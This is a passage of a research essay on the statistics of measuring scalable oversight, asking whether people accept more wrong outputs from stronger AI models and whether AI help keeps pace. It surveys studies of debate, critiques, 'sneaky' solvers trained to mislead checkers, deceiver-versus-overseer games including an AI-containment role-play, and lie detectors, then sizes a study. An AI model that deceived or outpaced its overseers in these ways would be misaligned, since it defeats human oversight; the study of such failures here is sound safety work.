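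The studies may not have had enough wrong answers with reliable labels. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks, looking for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected benchmarks most often because models already did too well on them. The screening model scored 95.8% on one test of finding hidden backdoors in code. Recchia and colleagues relied on domain experts to write or check every question, and got twelve wrong answers out of 48. A model that was right 95% of the time would have given them two or three wrong answers.

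### Underpowered for what?

Geoffrey Irving helped to invent debate as a method of oversight. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, he wrote that follow-on experiments in this literature had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that as a result too little empirical work got into the details.

The problem in question was the obfuscated argument, not a trend across models. Researchers had run into it when they tested debate with human judges. *Debate update* describes how a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Irving proposed building datasets that probe for such arguments and running more experiments with people. Adding raters won't reveal an obfuscated argument if the questions leave no room for one.

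Many of these studies had enough power for the question they asked. Recchia and colleagues had 90% power to detect the improvement they were looking for, Wen and colleagues could easily detect a 24-point rise, and Liu and colleagues found their pooled effect. Calling a study underpowered makes little sense without naming an effect, because data that can answer one question may be useless for another.

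But the reply doesn't help determine whether deception is outgrowing assistance. These studies have no statistical power to detect that trend, because none of them measured assisted false acceptance at more than one level of capability.

| Study | Policies | Raters | Wrong outputs | Judgments | Arms | Main analysis | What it could estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 2 per setting, about equally accurate | 35 and 10 | About 100 per setting | At least 500 per setting | No assistance | Change in error rate, tested across raters | Effect of one kind of training on F0, no slope |
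| Shi and colleagues | 2, about equally accurate, each with its own kind of help | 416 | About 1,370 and 1,450 | 35,613 | No help, candidate answers, subtasks | Votes of three raters, intervals across questions | Differences between arms, no slope |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 1 | More than 420 | About 76 with all arms | 3 to 5 per question | No help, candidate answers, subtasks | Votes and logistic mixed-effects models | Benefit for one model, no slope |
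| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 1 | 106 | 12 | 5,088 | Online research with and without AI guidance | Tests across raters, mixed-effects model | Benefit of guidance for one model, no slope |
| Liu and colleagues | No variation in capability | 369 | One false side in each of 68 debates | 369 | Debates with and without rhetorical devices | Logistic regression without terms for stories | Average effect of the devices, no slope |

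## What did it take to trace a trend across many models?

Other researchers have tracked oversight across five, 20 or 31 models, but each group reduced the work. Some had people judge only a few of the models, some offered AI help with only one, and some used AI judges instead of people. Nobody has yet measured how often people accept wrong outputs, with and without AI help, at many levels of policy strength.

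### Critiques from five models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five language models to summarize passages and critique such summaries. The models differed in both pretraining data and size, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted human-written examples after training.

People judged the outputs of all five models. They found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries but in fewer than 70% of the strongest model's. They also more often rated the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to critique improved faster than their ability to write summaries that are hard to critique.

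A critique that people rate as helpful has not necessarily changed anyone's verdict, so this result does not establish that assistance is outgrowing deception. The researchers tested the effect on verdicts by comparing people with and without critiques, but they used only critiques from the best model. In one part of that experiment, human writers had hidden a flaw in each summary. People found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, a benefit of 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. Because this comparison covers only one model, it cannot show how the benefit changes across models.

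The trend in critiques also leaves out the most important errors. If a summary counts as flawed only when an unaided person finds a flaw, the comparison excludes the flaws that people miss. Another result in the paper suggests that this matters. Models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider the improvement in critiques a fundamental trend.

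### Twenty debaters, three of them in front of people

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) covered far more levels of strength. Its judges answered two-choice questions about stories they could not read. In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser that had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In *debate*, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers.

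The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models, for example by having a model write several arguments and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. They ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and gave each debater an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The higher the debaters' rating, the more often GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer. But when the judge heard from only a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made it less accurate.

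These results translate into the terms used here. Let W be the share of cases in which the judge sides with the adviser, and C the judge's accuracy. Since the adviser is wrong exactly half the time, the false acceptance rate is

F = W − C + 50%

If W rises and C falls, F must rise. An opposing debater is a form of AI assistance that gets stronger along with the policy. In a debate, the false acceptance rate is 100% minus the judge's accuracy. So as persuasiveness grew, false acceptance rose without an opposing debater and fell with one, which is the opposite of divergence.

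The slope for advisers needs careful interpretation because the published line includes a point that nobody measured, at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The point is arithmetically correct, since an adviser who always convinces the judge is right half the time, but it pulls the line downward regardless of how the real advisers performed. The horizontal axis also shows persuasiveness to GPT-4-Turbo, which may differ from general capability.

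People judged only three of the 20 strengths. In the main test, 21 judges made 953 judgments of the strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141. A later experiment added 519 judgments of two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). It used different questions because no judge could see the same question twice.

The human results agree with the trend only at its two ends. The weaker advisers were less persuasive, and people judged debates between the weaker models less accurately. In between, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 produced very similar results with people, although their ratings are 139 points apart, more than twice the distance from Claude 2.1 to GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and language models. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference between the two models. If the 519 judgments were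 split evenly between two models and two methods, each combination had about 130, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

Collecting even this much human data took more than a thousand hours of paid work. Of the project's 6,476 human judgments, 2,362 came from trial rounds in which the researchers were still changing the prompts, word limits and models. Anyone planning a large human study should expect a similar overhead.

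### Misleading solutions from round to round

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring what happens as a model gets better at misleading people. They trained one language model to solve grade-school math problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did the same. After each round, they trained the small model on the latest solutions, then trained the large one against it again.

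In the main human study, 75 raters made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They were randomly assigned equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each checkpoint and worked for at most four hours. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solver, but solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to check as training went on.

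That study did not include the sneaky solver. The solver's trend comes from an earlier pilot in which ten raters had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data and label the graph as potentially flawed. Practice would have hidden part of the real decline, while fatigue would have exaggerated it. Because the raters saw the rounds in order, nobody can determine afterward which happened.

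The horizontal axis here is the training round, which again does not measure capability. The large model restarted from the same parameters in every round, so the rounds differ only in the small model it had to convince. At best, the pilot could show how false acceptance changes with more training in deception. None of the raters had AI help, so the pilot could not show a trend in the benefit of that help.

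### Separate slopes for overseer and deceiver

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated both trends at once, but without human judges. Language models played four games in which a deceiver tries to fool an overseer: a social deduction game, a debate, a search for hidden flaws in programs, and a role-play about keeping an AI system contained. Fourteen models took part in two of the games and 13 in the other two. Every model played both roles against the others and received separate ratings as overseer and deceiver.

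The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. For each role they fitted a line, with the option of a plateau at either end, and let a standard statistical criterion choose the shape. In an Elo system, the log-odds that the deceiver wins are

0.0058 × (deceiver's rating − overseer's rating)

If the overseer and deceiver both gain g points of general capability, the log-odds change by 0.0058 × (m_D − m_O) × g, where m_D and m_O are the slopes for deceivers and overseers. Deception therefore becomes more likely to succeed whenever the deceiver's slope is steeper.

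The overseer's slope was steeper in three games, and the deceiver's was steeper in one, the search for hidden flaws. In the debate and the role-play, stronger deceivers did hardly any better than weak ones. In the search for hidden flaws, stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but these were about as likely to escape the overseer as working flaws from weaker models, so deception was not really becoming more subtle.

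Engels and colleagues give each rating a confidence interval, obtained by resampling the game results 200 times. These intervals leave out the scatter of the models around the line, so they don't show whether this ordering would hold for other models. A slope of 1 means that one extra point of general rating brings one extra point in the game. If the models typically lie 50 rating points from the line, then with the Arena ratings of these 14 models, each slope would have a standard error of 0.17, and the two slopes would have to differ by about 0.5 to be significantly different. That calculation treats the models as independent, although 11 of the 14 came from Meta or Google.

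The results also depend on the choice of questions. Stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of debate questions, but neither role improved much on the fourth. Each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Arena points stronger than the first overseer, using a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. The estimates range from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. But the weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so these figures assume that the fitted lines continue well beyond the data.

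Replacing people with models made the scale of this work possible. The role-play alone took 50 games for every pairing of 13 models, or about 8,450 games. The researchers also had to instruct the models to deceive instead of studying deception that arises from training, because many of the models were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned to deceive.

### Measured values of checkpoint scatter

The number of policies a study needs depends heavily on how widely they scatter around the trend, and the best figures so far on that scatter come from tests of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score. The rank correlation between capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings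 match exactly.

Readers can fit a straight line to the published scores for each model and see how far the models fall from it. Accuracy here is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers.

| Detector | Models | Rise from weakest to strongest model | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the model's reasoning | 31 | 21 points | 10 points |
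| Probe of internal activations, trained on factual statements | 31 | 13 | 6 |
| Probe of internal activations after the question "did you lie?" | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 28 | 8 | 5 |

With about 5,000 answers per model, sampling error is around half a percentage point, so nearly all of this distance comes from variation between models. Four models had the same capability score, 42, but the first probe's accuracy on them was 95%, 95%, 86% and 85%.

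The figure for the AI judge is larger partly because a straight line was fitted to data that are closer to a step. The judge did little better than chance on three of the weaker models and was right more than 90% of the time on most of the others.

With 31 models, the 95% interval for the first probe's 13-point rise runs from about 5 to 20 points. Five evenly spaced models with the same scatter would have given an interval of about 26 points either way, too wide to distinguish the rise from zero. The 31-model interval may still be too narrow, since 17 of the models come from just two families, Qwen and Gemma.

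Some of the scatter comes from the detectors rather than the policies. Cooney and colleagues trained three of the four detectors anew for each model, and small changes could affect the results a lot. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 whether it had been honest instead of whether it had lied, the second probe's accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. A fixed group of human raters would not add this variation, but they might find deception easier to detect in one model's style than in another's. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a scatter of 5 to 10 points in human studies, though nobody has measured it there.

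This study also covered many models by using an easier kind of lie, the kind a model tells on instruction. The median accuracy of the three detectors other than the AI judge fell from 81–85% to 50–65% on models trained to hide something. Those models were all versions of two closely related base models, so testing them can't show whether the upward trend holds for this kind of deception.

### A human trend across two dozen models

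Research on political persuasion shows that one experiment can measure people's responses to many models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages by 24 language models, covering ten US political issues, on 25,982 people, or about a thousand people and 30 messages per model. Persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal increase in size added less persuasiveness than the last. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic.

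In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people talk with 19 models about 707 issues. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Individual models again varied widely around this trend. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by about as much as the trend would predict for a hundredfold increase in computation.

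These experiments could include so many models because each participant had an easy task. They stated an opinion, read a message or had a short conversation, and stated their opinion again. They did not have to check anything, and many of the political positions had no correct answer to check against. Someone can move five points toward a false claim and still reject it, and a rater can accept a wrong program without having had a prior opinion of it. Because a change in belief is not the same as a false acceptance, the 1.6 points can't be used as the slope of F0.

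Persuasion research is more relevant to oversight when it tests claims that are true or false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims in conversations with people. False claims were as persuasive as true ones when people were unsure of the answer, but relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. Truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the paper tentatively suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. If so, raters would accept more false claims as models became more capable, especially on questions where they begin without an opinion. But comparing language models with people does not show a trend across models, and the paper offers other explanations for the smaller advantage, such as models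 arguing better for positions they are biased toward.

### Can AI judges replace human raters?

AI judges are attractive because they remove the main constraint on everything above. They can judge every output of every policy in both arms, and they let an experimenter who finds a mistake in the instructions rerun the whole study. They don't get tired or remember the previous story. Kirchner and colleagues add that an experimenter can choose how much weaker the judge is than the policy, which is impossible with people. The researchers were surprised that solutions also became easier for people to check as they became easier for a small model. The evidence for this comes from the main study with 75 raters for helpful solutions, but from the flawed pilot for misleading ones.

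An AI judge can be less accurate than a person and still be useful for measuring a trend. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were right 88% of the time and the best AI judge 76%. AI judges would still measure the correct slope if they were always 12 points worse, but not if their error changed with the strength of the policy.

Output length could bias an AI judge. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favored longer arguments, even when they were of lower quality. Suppose an AI judge accepts wrong outputs 2 percentage points more often for every extra 100 words, while length doesn't affect human raters. If outputs grow from 400 words for the weakest policy to 1,200 for the strongest, length alone would raise the AI judge's false acceptance rate by 16 points, a rise that human raters would not show. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments to reduce this bias. They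 also ran every AI judgment twice with the answers swapped, because the judges tended to prefer one position. Such remedies work only for biases the experimenter already knows about.

Repeating the judgments doesn't remove these errors, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a majority vote among three runs of GPT-4-Turbo cut its errors by 19%, and more votes did not help. Combining six people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%, cutting errors by more than half. The AI judge was overconfident while people were underconfident, so discarding uncertain verdicts would affect them differently.

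Using the same model to help create the policies and then judge them is another problem. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select the most persuasive arguments and to judge the debates. When a different model selected the arguments, the relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy was weaker, so part of the original trend may reflect how well the debaters suited GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

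AI judges can show where a trend might exist, which tasks produce widely scattered results, and which policies are worth the expense of human judging. On present evidence, they can't establish that *people* accept more wrong outputs from stronger policies. The one direct comparison of AI and human judges across policy strengths covered three models, and the AI and human judges disagreed about how far apart two of them were. Researchers still need human judgments of at least some policies at every level of strength, either alone or to correct a larger set of AI judgments.

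## What would a large enough study look like?

None of the studies described so far measured assisted false acceptance at enough levels of capability to show a trend. The number of checkpoints, raters and wrong outputs needed depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much policies of the same strength differ. But an experimenter can assume plausible values, simulate the study many times, and count how often it detects a rise of a given size.

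### Simulating the study before running it

Card and colleagues recommend simulation because most evaluations of language models don't fit the standard formulas for power. For the assisted arm of an oversight study, the procedure is:

1. Fix the design: the checkpoints and their capabilities, the number of raters, and how many wrong outputs from each checkpoint each rater judges.
2. Assume a true trend, such as a rise from 10% to 35%, and a size for each source of variation. The software works in log-odds, so these values need converting. Near a rate of 50%, a checkpoint scatter of 5 points is about 0.2.
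3. Draw a random deviation from the trend for every checkpoint, rater and output.
4. Add these up to get the probability that each rater accepts each output, and draw a verdict with that probability.
5. Fit the planned regression to the simulated verdicts and run the planned test.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The power is the share of simulated studies that find a significant rise. A significant fall counts as a miss.
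7. Run everything again with a true rise of zero. If many more than 5% of these studies find a trend, the analysis is at fault and a larger sample won't help.

Card and colleagues simulated 200 experiments for each setting. If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 200 simulations has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and 2,000 simulations reduce it to 0.9. Their simulation of human ratings needed seven assumed values: the baseline score, the difference between two models, and five kinds of variation among raters, items and single ratings. A simulation of a trend study must also include how much checkpoints scatter around the trend, because omitting this would greatly exaggerate the power.

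### Why a small pilot cannot settle the sample size

Researchers often take the assumed values from a pilot study. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, tested how well this works for effect size. In one simulation, an experiment truly needed 2,008 participants. They simulated 1,000 pilots with 100 participants each and calculated the required sample size from each pilot's result. The middle 90% of these estimates ranged from 12 to 7,109, and half were 112 or lower.

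They advise choosing an effect size for its practical importance, or calculating the minimum detectable effect of an affordable study. Pilots are still useful for estimating how much individual outcomes vary, which takes far less data than estimating an effect size.

Checkpoint scatter, however, is hard to estimate from a small pilot. Four checkpoints leave only two degrees of freedom, so if the estimate is 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 31 points, even with unlimited judgments. With twelve checkpoints it would run from 3.5 to 8.8, but a pilot of that size is nearly the full study. The experimenter should therefore report power for a range of assumed scatter values, as Card and colleagues recommend.

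A recent paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used simulations based on pilot data to set sample sizes. In its experiments, people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a language model, that had been right or wrong in earlier conversations. The targets were 120 participants for the first experiment, 400 for the third and 300 for the fourth. After exclusions, 123, 420 and 386 remained.

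The third experiment divided its 420 people among eight conditions, with 39 to 61 in each. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser with a good record persuaded 67% of them of a false answer, and one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A good record raised the persuasion rate by 46 points with feedback and lowered it by 10 points without it. The experiment easily detected this 56-point interaction.

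With about 50 people per condition, an interaction must be nearly 40 points to be detected with 80% power. That sample is large enough for a study of feedback, but far too small to detect a 5-point increase in the benefit of assistance. Each experiment also used a single language model, so its simulations did not need to include variation among models.

### A design for the assisted arm

The design below has ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 40 raters. Each rater judges five wrong outputs from every checkpoint, which makes 200 judgments per checkpoint and 2,000 in total. All of the following values are assumptions:

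| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint scatter | 5 points |
| Standard deviation between raters in how much their false acceptance rises | 15 points |
| False acceptance rates | Near 50%, where sampling error is largest |
| Share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from differences between outputs | 20% |

Scatter and sampling error contribute to the variance of the slope as in the earlier formula. Differences between raters add 15²/40, or 5.6. Rater leniency cancels, because every rater judges every checkpoint equally often. If each output gets only one judgment, sampling error already includes the differences between outputs. But if the strong policies supply only 50 wrong outputs each and four people judge every one, the sampling variance of a checkpoint's rate rises from 12.5 to

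2,500 × (0.20/50 + 0.80/200) = 20

The minimum detectable slope is the standard error times a multiplier that falls from 5.7 with four checkpoints to 3.2 with ten and 3.0 with fifteen. With 200 judgments at every checkpoint, it comes to:

| Checkpoints | Scatter and sampling error only | Plus differences between raters | Plus only 50 different outputs per checkpoint | 200 different outputs, but scatter of 10 points |
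|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 points | 48 points | 53 points | 82 points |
| 6 | 28 | 29 | 31 | 48 |
| 8 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 39 |
| 10 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 34 |
| 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 28 |

So ten checkpoints are enough to detect the 25-point rise in the running example. With five, a study could reliably detect only rises of about 27 points or more, even with unlimited judgments and identical raters.

The scatter matters much more than anything to do with raters or outputs. The next table gives the power to detect a 25-point rise if the assumed scatter is wrong:

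| True checkpoint scatter | 6 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 68% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 71% |

An experimenter who expects a scatter of 5 points but can't rule out 10 should report that ten checkpoints give between 53% and 92% power. These figures come from the variance formula, and the experimenter should check them by simulating the planned regression before recruiting raters.

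### What the unassisted arm adds

The assisted arm alone can show divergence, but explaining it requires the unassisted arm, which can be smaller. Suppose 20 other raters judge 100 wrong outputs per checkpoint without help, and leniency has a standard deviation of 11 points between raters. Suppose the scatter in the two arms correlates at 0.5, so the benefit also scatters by 5 points.

| Question | Smallest detectable effect | Running example |
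|---|---|---|
| Does false acceptance rise with help? | 21 points | 25 points |
| Does it rise without help? | 25 | 30 |
| Does help reduce it on average? | 12 | 12.5 |
| Does the benefit of help grow? | 28 | 5 |

The design is sufficient to answer the first three questions, though only barely for the third. Doubling the unassisted arm to match the assisted one would lower the last figure only from 28 to 25 points.

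Reliably detecting a 5-point growth in the benefit would take about 94 checkpoints, even with unlimited judgments and identical raters. If the benefit didn't scatter between policies, ten checkpoints would be enough, but each arm would need about 20,000 judgments of wrong outputs. An experimenter should therefore estimate the trend in the benefit and report its interval rather than promise to detect a small change.

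### What it would cost

Making 2,000 judgments takes 100 hours at three minutes each, or 333 hours at ten minutes each. The unassisted arm adds another 1,000 judgments. Raters also have to judge correct outputs, and including as many of these as incorrect ones doubles the total to 6,000 judgments.

The fourth experiment on trust in wrong assistants paid participants $16.50 an hour, which is the first price below. The other prices and the times for checking and writing questions are assumptions.

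| Expense | Amount | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, 3 minutes per judgment | 300 hours | $16.50 | $5,000 |
| Raters, 10 minutes per judgment | 1,000 hours | $16.50 | $16,500 |
| Experts who check 2,000 supposed errors for 10 minutes each | 333 hours | $100 | $33,000 |
| Ten training runs like those of Chandna and colleagues | 5,760 processor-hours | $3 | $17,000 |
| Experts who write 4,000 new questions, one hour each | 4,000 hours | $100 | $400,000 |

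The last row applies if existing questions are unsuitable and the strongest policy is wrong 5% of the time. At that error rate, getting 200 errors takes 4,000 questions, although the same questions can serve all ten policies. Ordinary raters are the cheapest part of such a study. If only specialists can judge the outputs, rating is no longer the cheapest part, because specialists would cost $100,000 at $100 an hour and ten minutes per judgment.

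Extra money is better spent on more checkpoints than on more judgments per checkpoint. Adding five checkpoints to the assisted arm, each with 200 judgments of wrong outputs and 200 of correct ones, takes another 100 hours at three minutes per judgment and lowers the minimum detectable slope from 21 to 17 points. Doubling the judgments at the original ten checkpoints takes another 200 hours and lowers it only to 19. For existing models, the main expense of adding a checkpoint is finding its wrong outputs.

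### Can AI judges reduce the number of human judgments?

An AI judge can supplement human raters, though not replace them, through *prediction-powered inference*. The AI judge gives a verdict on every output, people judge a random sample, and comparing their verdicts on that sample shows how far off the AI judge is. Suppose the AI judge accepts 45% of 2,000 wrong outputs. On the 200 that people also judge, it accepts 44% and people accept 52%. The corrected estimate of the human acceptance rate is 45% plus the 8-point difference, or 53%.

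This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the AI judge is, as long as the human-judged sample is random. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) confirms in simulations that biased AI verdicts produce false positives without the correction. An oversight study needs a human-judged sample from every checkpoint, because the AI judge's bias may change with the strength of the policy. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), also gives a version for regression coefficients, so the method works for slopes.

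How many human judgments it saves depends on how well the AI judge predicts them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for yes-or-no verdicts. With m human judgments and very many AI verdicts, it is close to

(rate of disagreement − bias²) / m

An estimate from m human judgments alone has a variance of about 0.25/m when the rate is near 50%. At that rate, adding an unbiased AI judge that disagrees with people on 20% of outputs saves 20% of the human judgments, but adding one that disagrees on 30% makes the estimate less precise than using human judgments alone.

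A refined version avoids this by giving less weight to a poor AI judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this version reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between the AI's predictions and the human labels. If the two disagree on 20% of outputs, the correlation is 0.6, so the study needs about 36% fewer human labels. But the weight has to be estimated, and with very few human labels the method can still do worse than human judgments alone. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* therefore requires at least 15 human labels.

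AI ratings can replace more human ratings when the human ratings are easier to predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a study that would need 200 human ratings without AI ratings. If R² is 0.7, it needs only 100 with AI ratings of 400 items, or 65 with AI ratings of 2,000. It would still need at least 60 however many AI ratings were added. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), adding AI labels to 500 human labels was as useful as collecting between 30% and more than 300% more human labels, depending on the quantity estimated.

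An oversight study would probably save less, since people often disagree about the same output. If differences between outputs account for only 20% of the variance in single verdicts, as assumed above, even an AI judge that predicted exactly what share of people would accept each output could save at most 20% of the judgments. Combining AI judges doesn't raise this limit. Their errors are correlated, so a large panel may be worth only a few independent votes, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

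The method has two further drawbacks for measuring a trend. First, it reduces sampling error but not checkpoint scatter, so in the ten-checkpoint design, an R² of 0.36 would lower the minimum detectable slope by only about one point if the number of human judgments stayed the same. Second, it needs many more outputs than people judge, and here every output has to be a confirmed error. For strong policies, those errors are scarce, while the rater time the method saves is cheap.

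Using an AI judge to predict human ratings is more attractive when the human raters are specialists and errors are common. Kim suggests concentrating human ratings where the AI judge predicts them poorly, which reduced the number needed by up to 13% in her examples. In an oversight study, that could mean collecting more human judgments of the strongest policies.

### Shared outputs, early stopping and pooled data

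If both arms judge the same wrong outputs, the unassisted arm needs no additional ones. This also removes some noise from the estimated benefit, because an unusually misleading output raises false acceptance in both arms. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how much this kind of pairing helps when comparing language models with versions compressed to use less memory. The two versions typically differed in correctness on only 12% of questions, so pairing cut the number of questions needed to about a quarter.

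People are less consistent, so pairing reduced the number of judgments needed by only about 40% in the earlier example. It doesn't reduce the number needed to test for divergence, because that test uses only the assisted arm.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines pairing with automatic scores to compare translation systems. The amount of human annotation this saves depends on how well the automatic scores predict the *difference* between the human scores of two translations. To reduce the annotation needed to measure the benefit of assistance, an AI judge would have to predict which errors people catch only with help. An AI judge that predicts overall acceptance well may still be bad at this.

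A stopping rule can end the study early if the trend is clear. Testing at the usual 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the false positive rate to about 8%. Requiring a p-value below 0.029 each time keeps the rate at 5%. If the true rise is 25 points, about three quarters of studies with the ten-checkpoint design could stop after half the judgments.

The halfway test must include all ten checkpoints, because stopping after the five weakest would leave the stronger half untested. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the trend. Fixing the stopping rule in advance matters because early results can mislead, as they nearly did when Recchia and colleagues' first wave of participants suggested that AI guidance did harm.

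Pooling data helps most when each laboratory contributes different policies. Under the assumptions above, one laboratory with five checkpoints and 40 raters can detect a rise of about 35 points. Three such laboratories together can detect a rise of 14 points if they share the same underlying trend. If the trends differ between laboratories with a standard deviation of 8 points, for example because they use different tasks, the smallest detectable average trend is about 37 points. If all three laboratories judge the same five policies, pooling doesn't reduce checkpoint scatter.

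The laboratories therefore need to agree on the tasks, the assistant, the time limit, the share of wrong outputs and the capability scale. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a standard form for recording how researchers chose the outputs, who judged them, what training the evaluators had, and the sample's statistical power. Laboratories could fill in such a form before collecting data to check whether their studies are similar enough to combine.

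### What a claim of no divergence requires

A study that finds no significant rise hasn't shown that assistance keeps pace with deception. An *equivalence test* starts by assuming that a meaningful effect exists. The researcher sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, it succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) applies this approach to regression coefficients, including slopes.

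Only a rise matters for divergence, so one of the two tests is enough. With a margin of 18 points, the test passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the slope of F1 is below 18. If F1 truly doesn't change, the ten-checkpoint design would pass about 80% of the time. If F1 truly rises by 5 points, the chance falls to 57%. As Singh points out, the required sample grows without limit as the true effect approaches the margin.

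Suppose the study estimates a rise of 6 points with a standard error of 6.5. The 95% interval runs from −9 to 21, so the divergence is not statistically significant. But the upper end of the 90% interval is just over 18, so the study can't rule out a rise of 18 points either. The result is inconclusive. If the estimated rise were 2 points with the same standard error, the upper end of the 90% interval would be 14, and the study could rule out a rise of 18.

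An 18-point margin is generous. If the true slope is zero and scatter is 5 points, ruling out a 10-point rise with 80% power would take about 30 checkpoints, 6,000 judgments of wrong outputs and 120 raters. When sampling error is the only problem, halving the margin quadruples the required sample. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale of translation quality takes 10,000 perfect human judgments.

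Showing that a difference lies within a set margin in either direction takes more data than showing a rise. Singh's sample-size formula requires a margin of 2.49 standard errors. When the true difference is zero, this gives each of the two tests, one for each direction, 80% power, but both succeed only about 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, the margin has to be 2.93 standard errors.

Researchers should justify the margin before seeing the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between annotators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margin its data could support. It treats such margins only as bounds on the effect, and counts a result as inconclusive if the bound is too wide to be useful. Singh examined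 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

The margin in an oversight study should depend on how much harm the additional errors would do. If the strongest policy is wrong 5% of the time, a 10-point rise in assisted false acceptance lets through 5 more errors per 1,000 outputs. That may be tolerable in summaries of news articles but not in code that controls medical devices.
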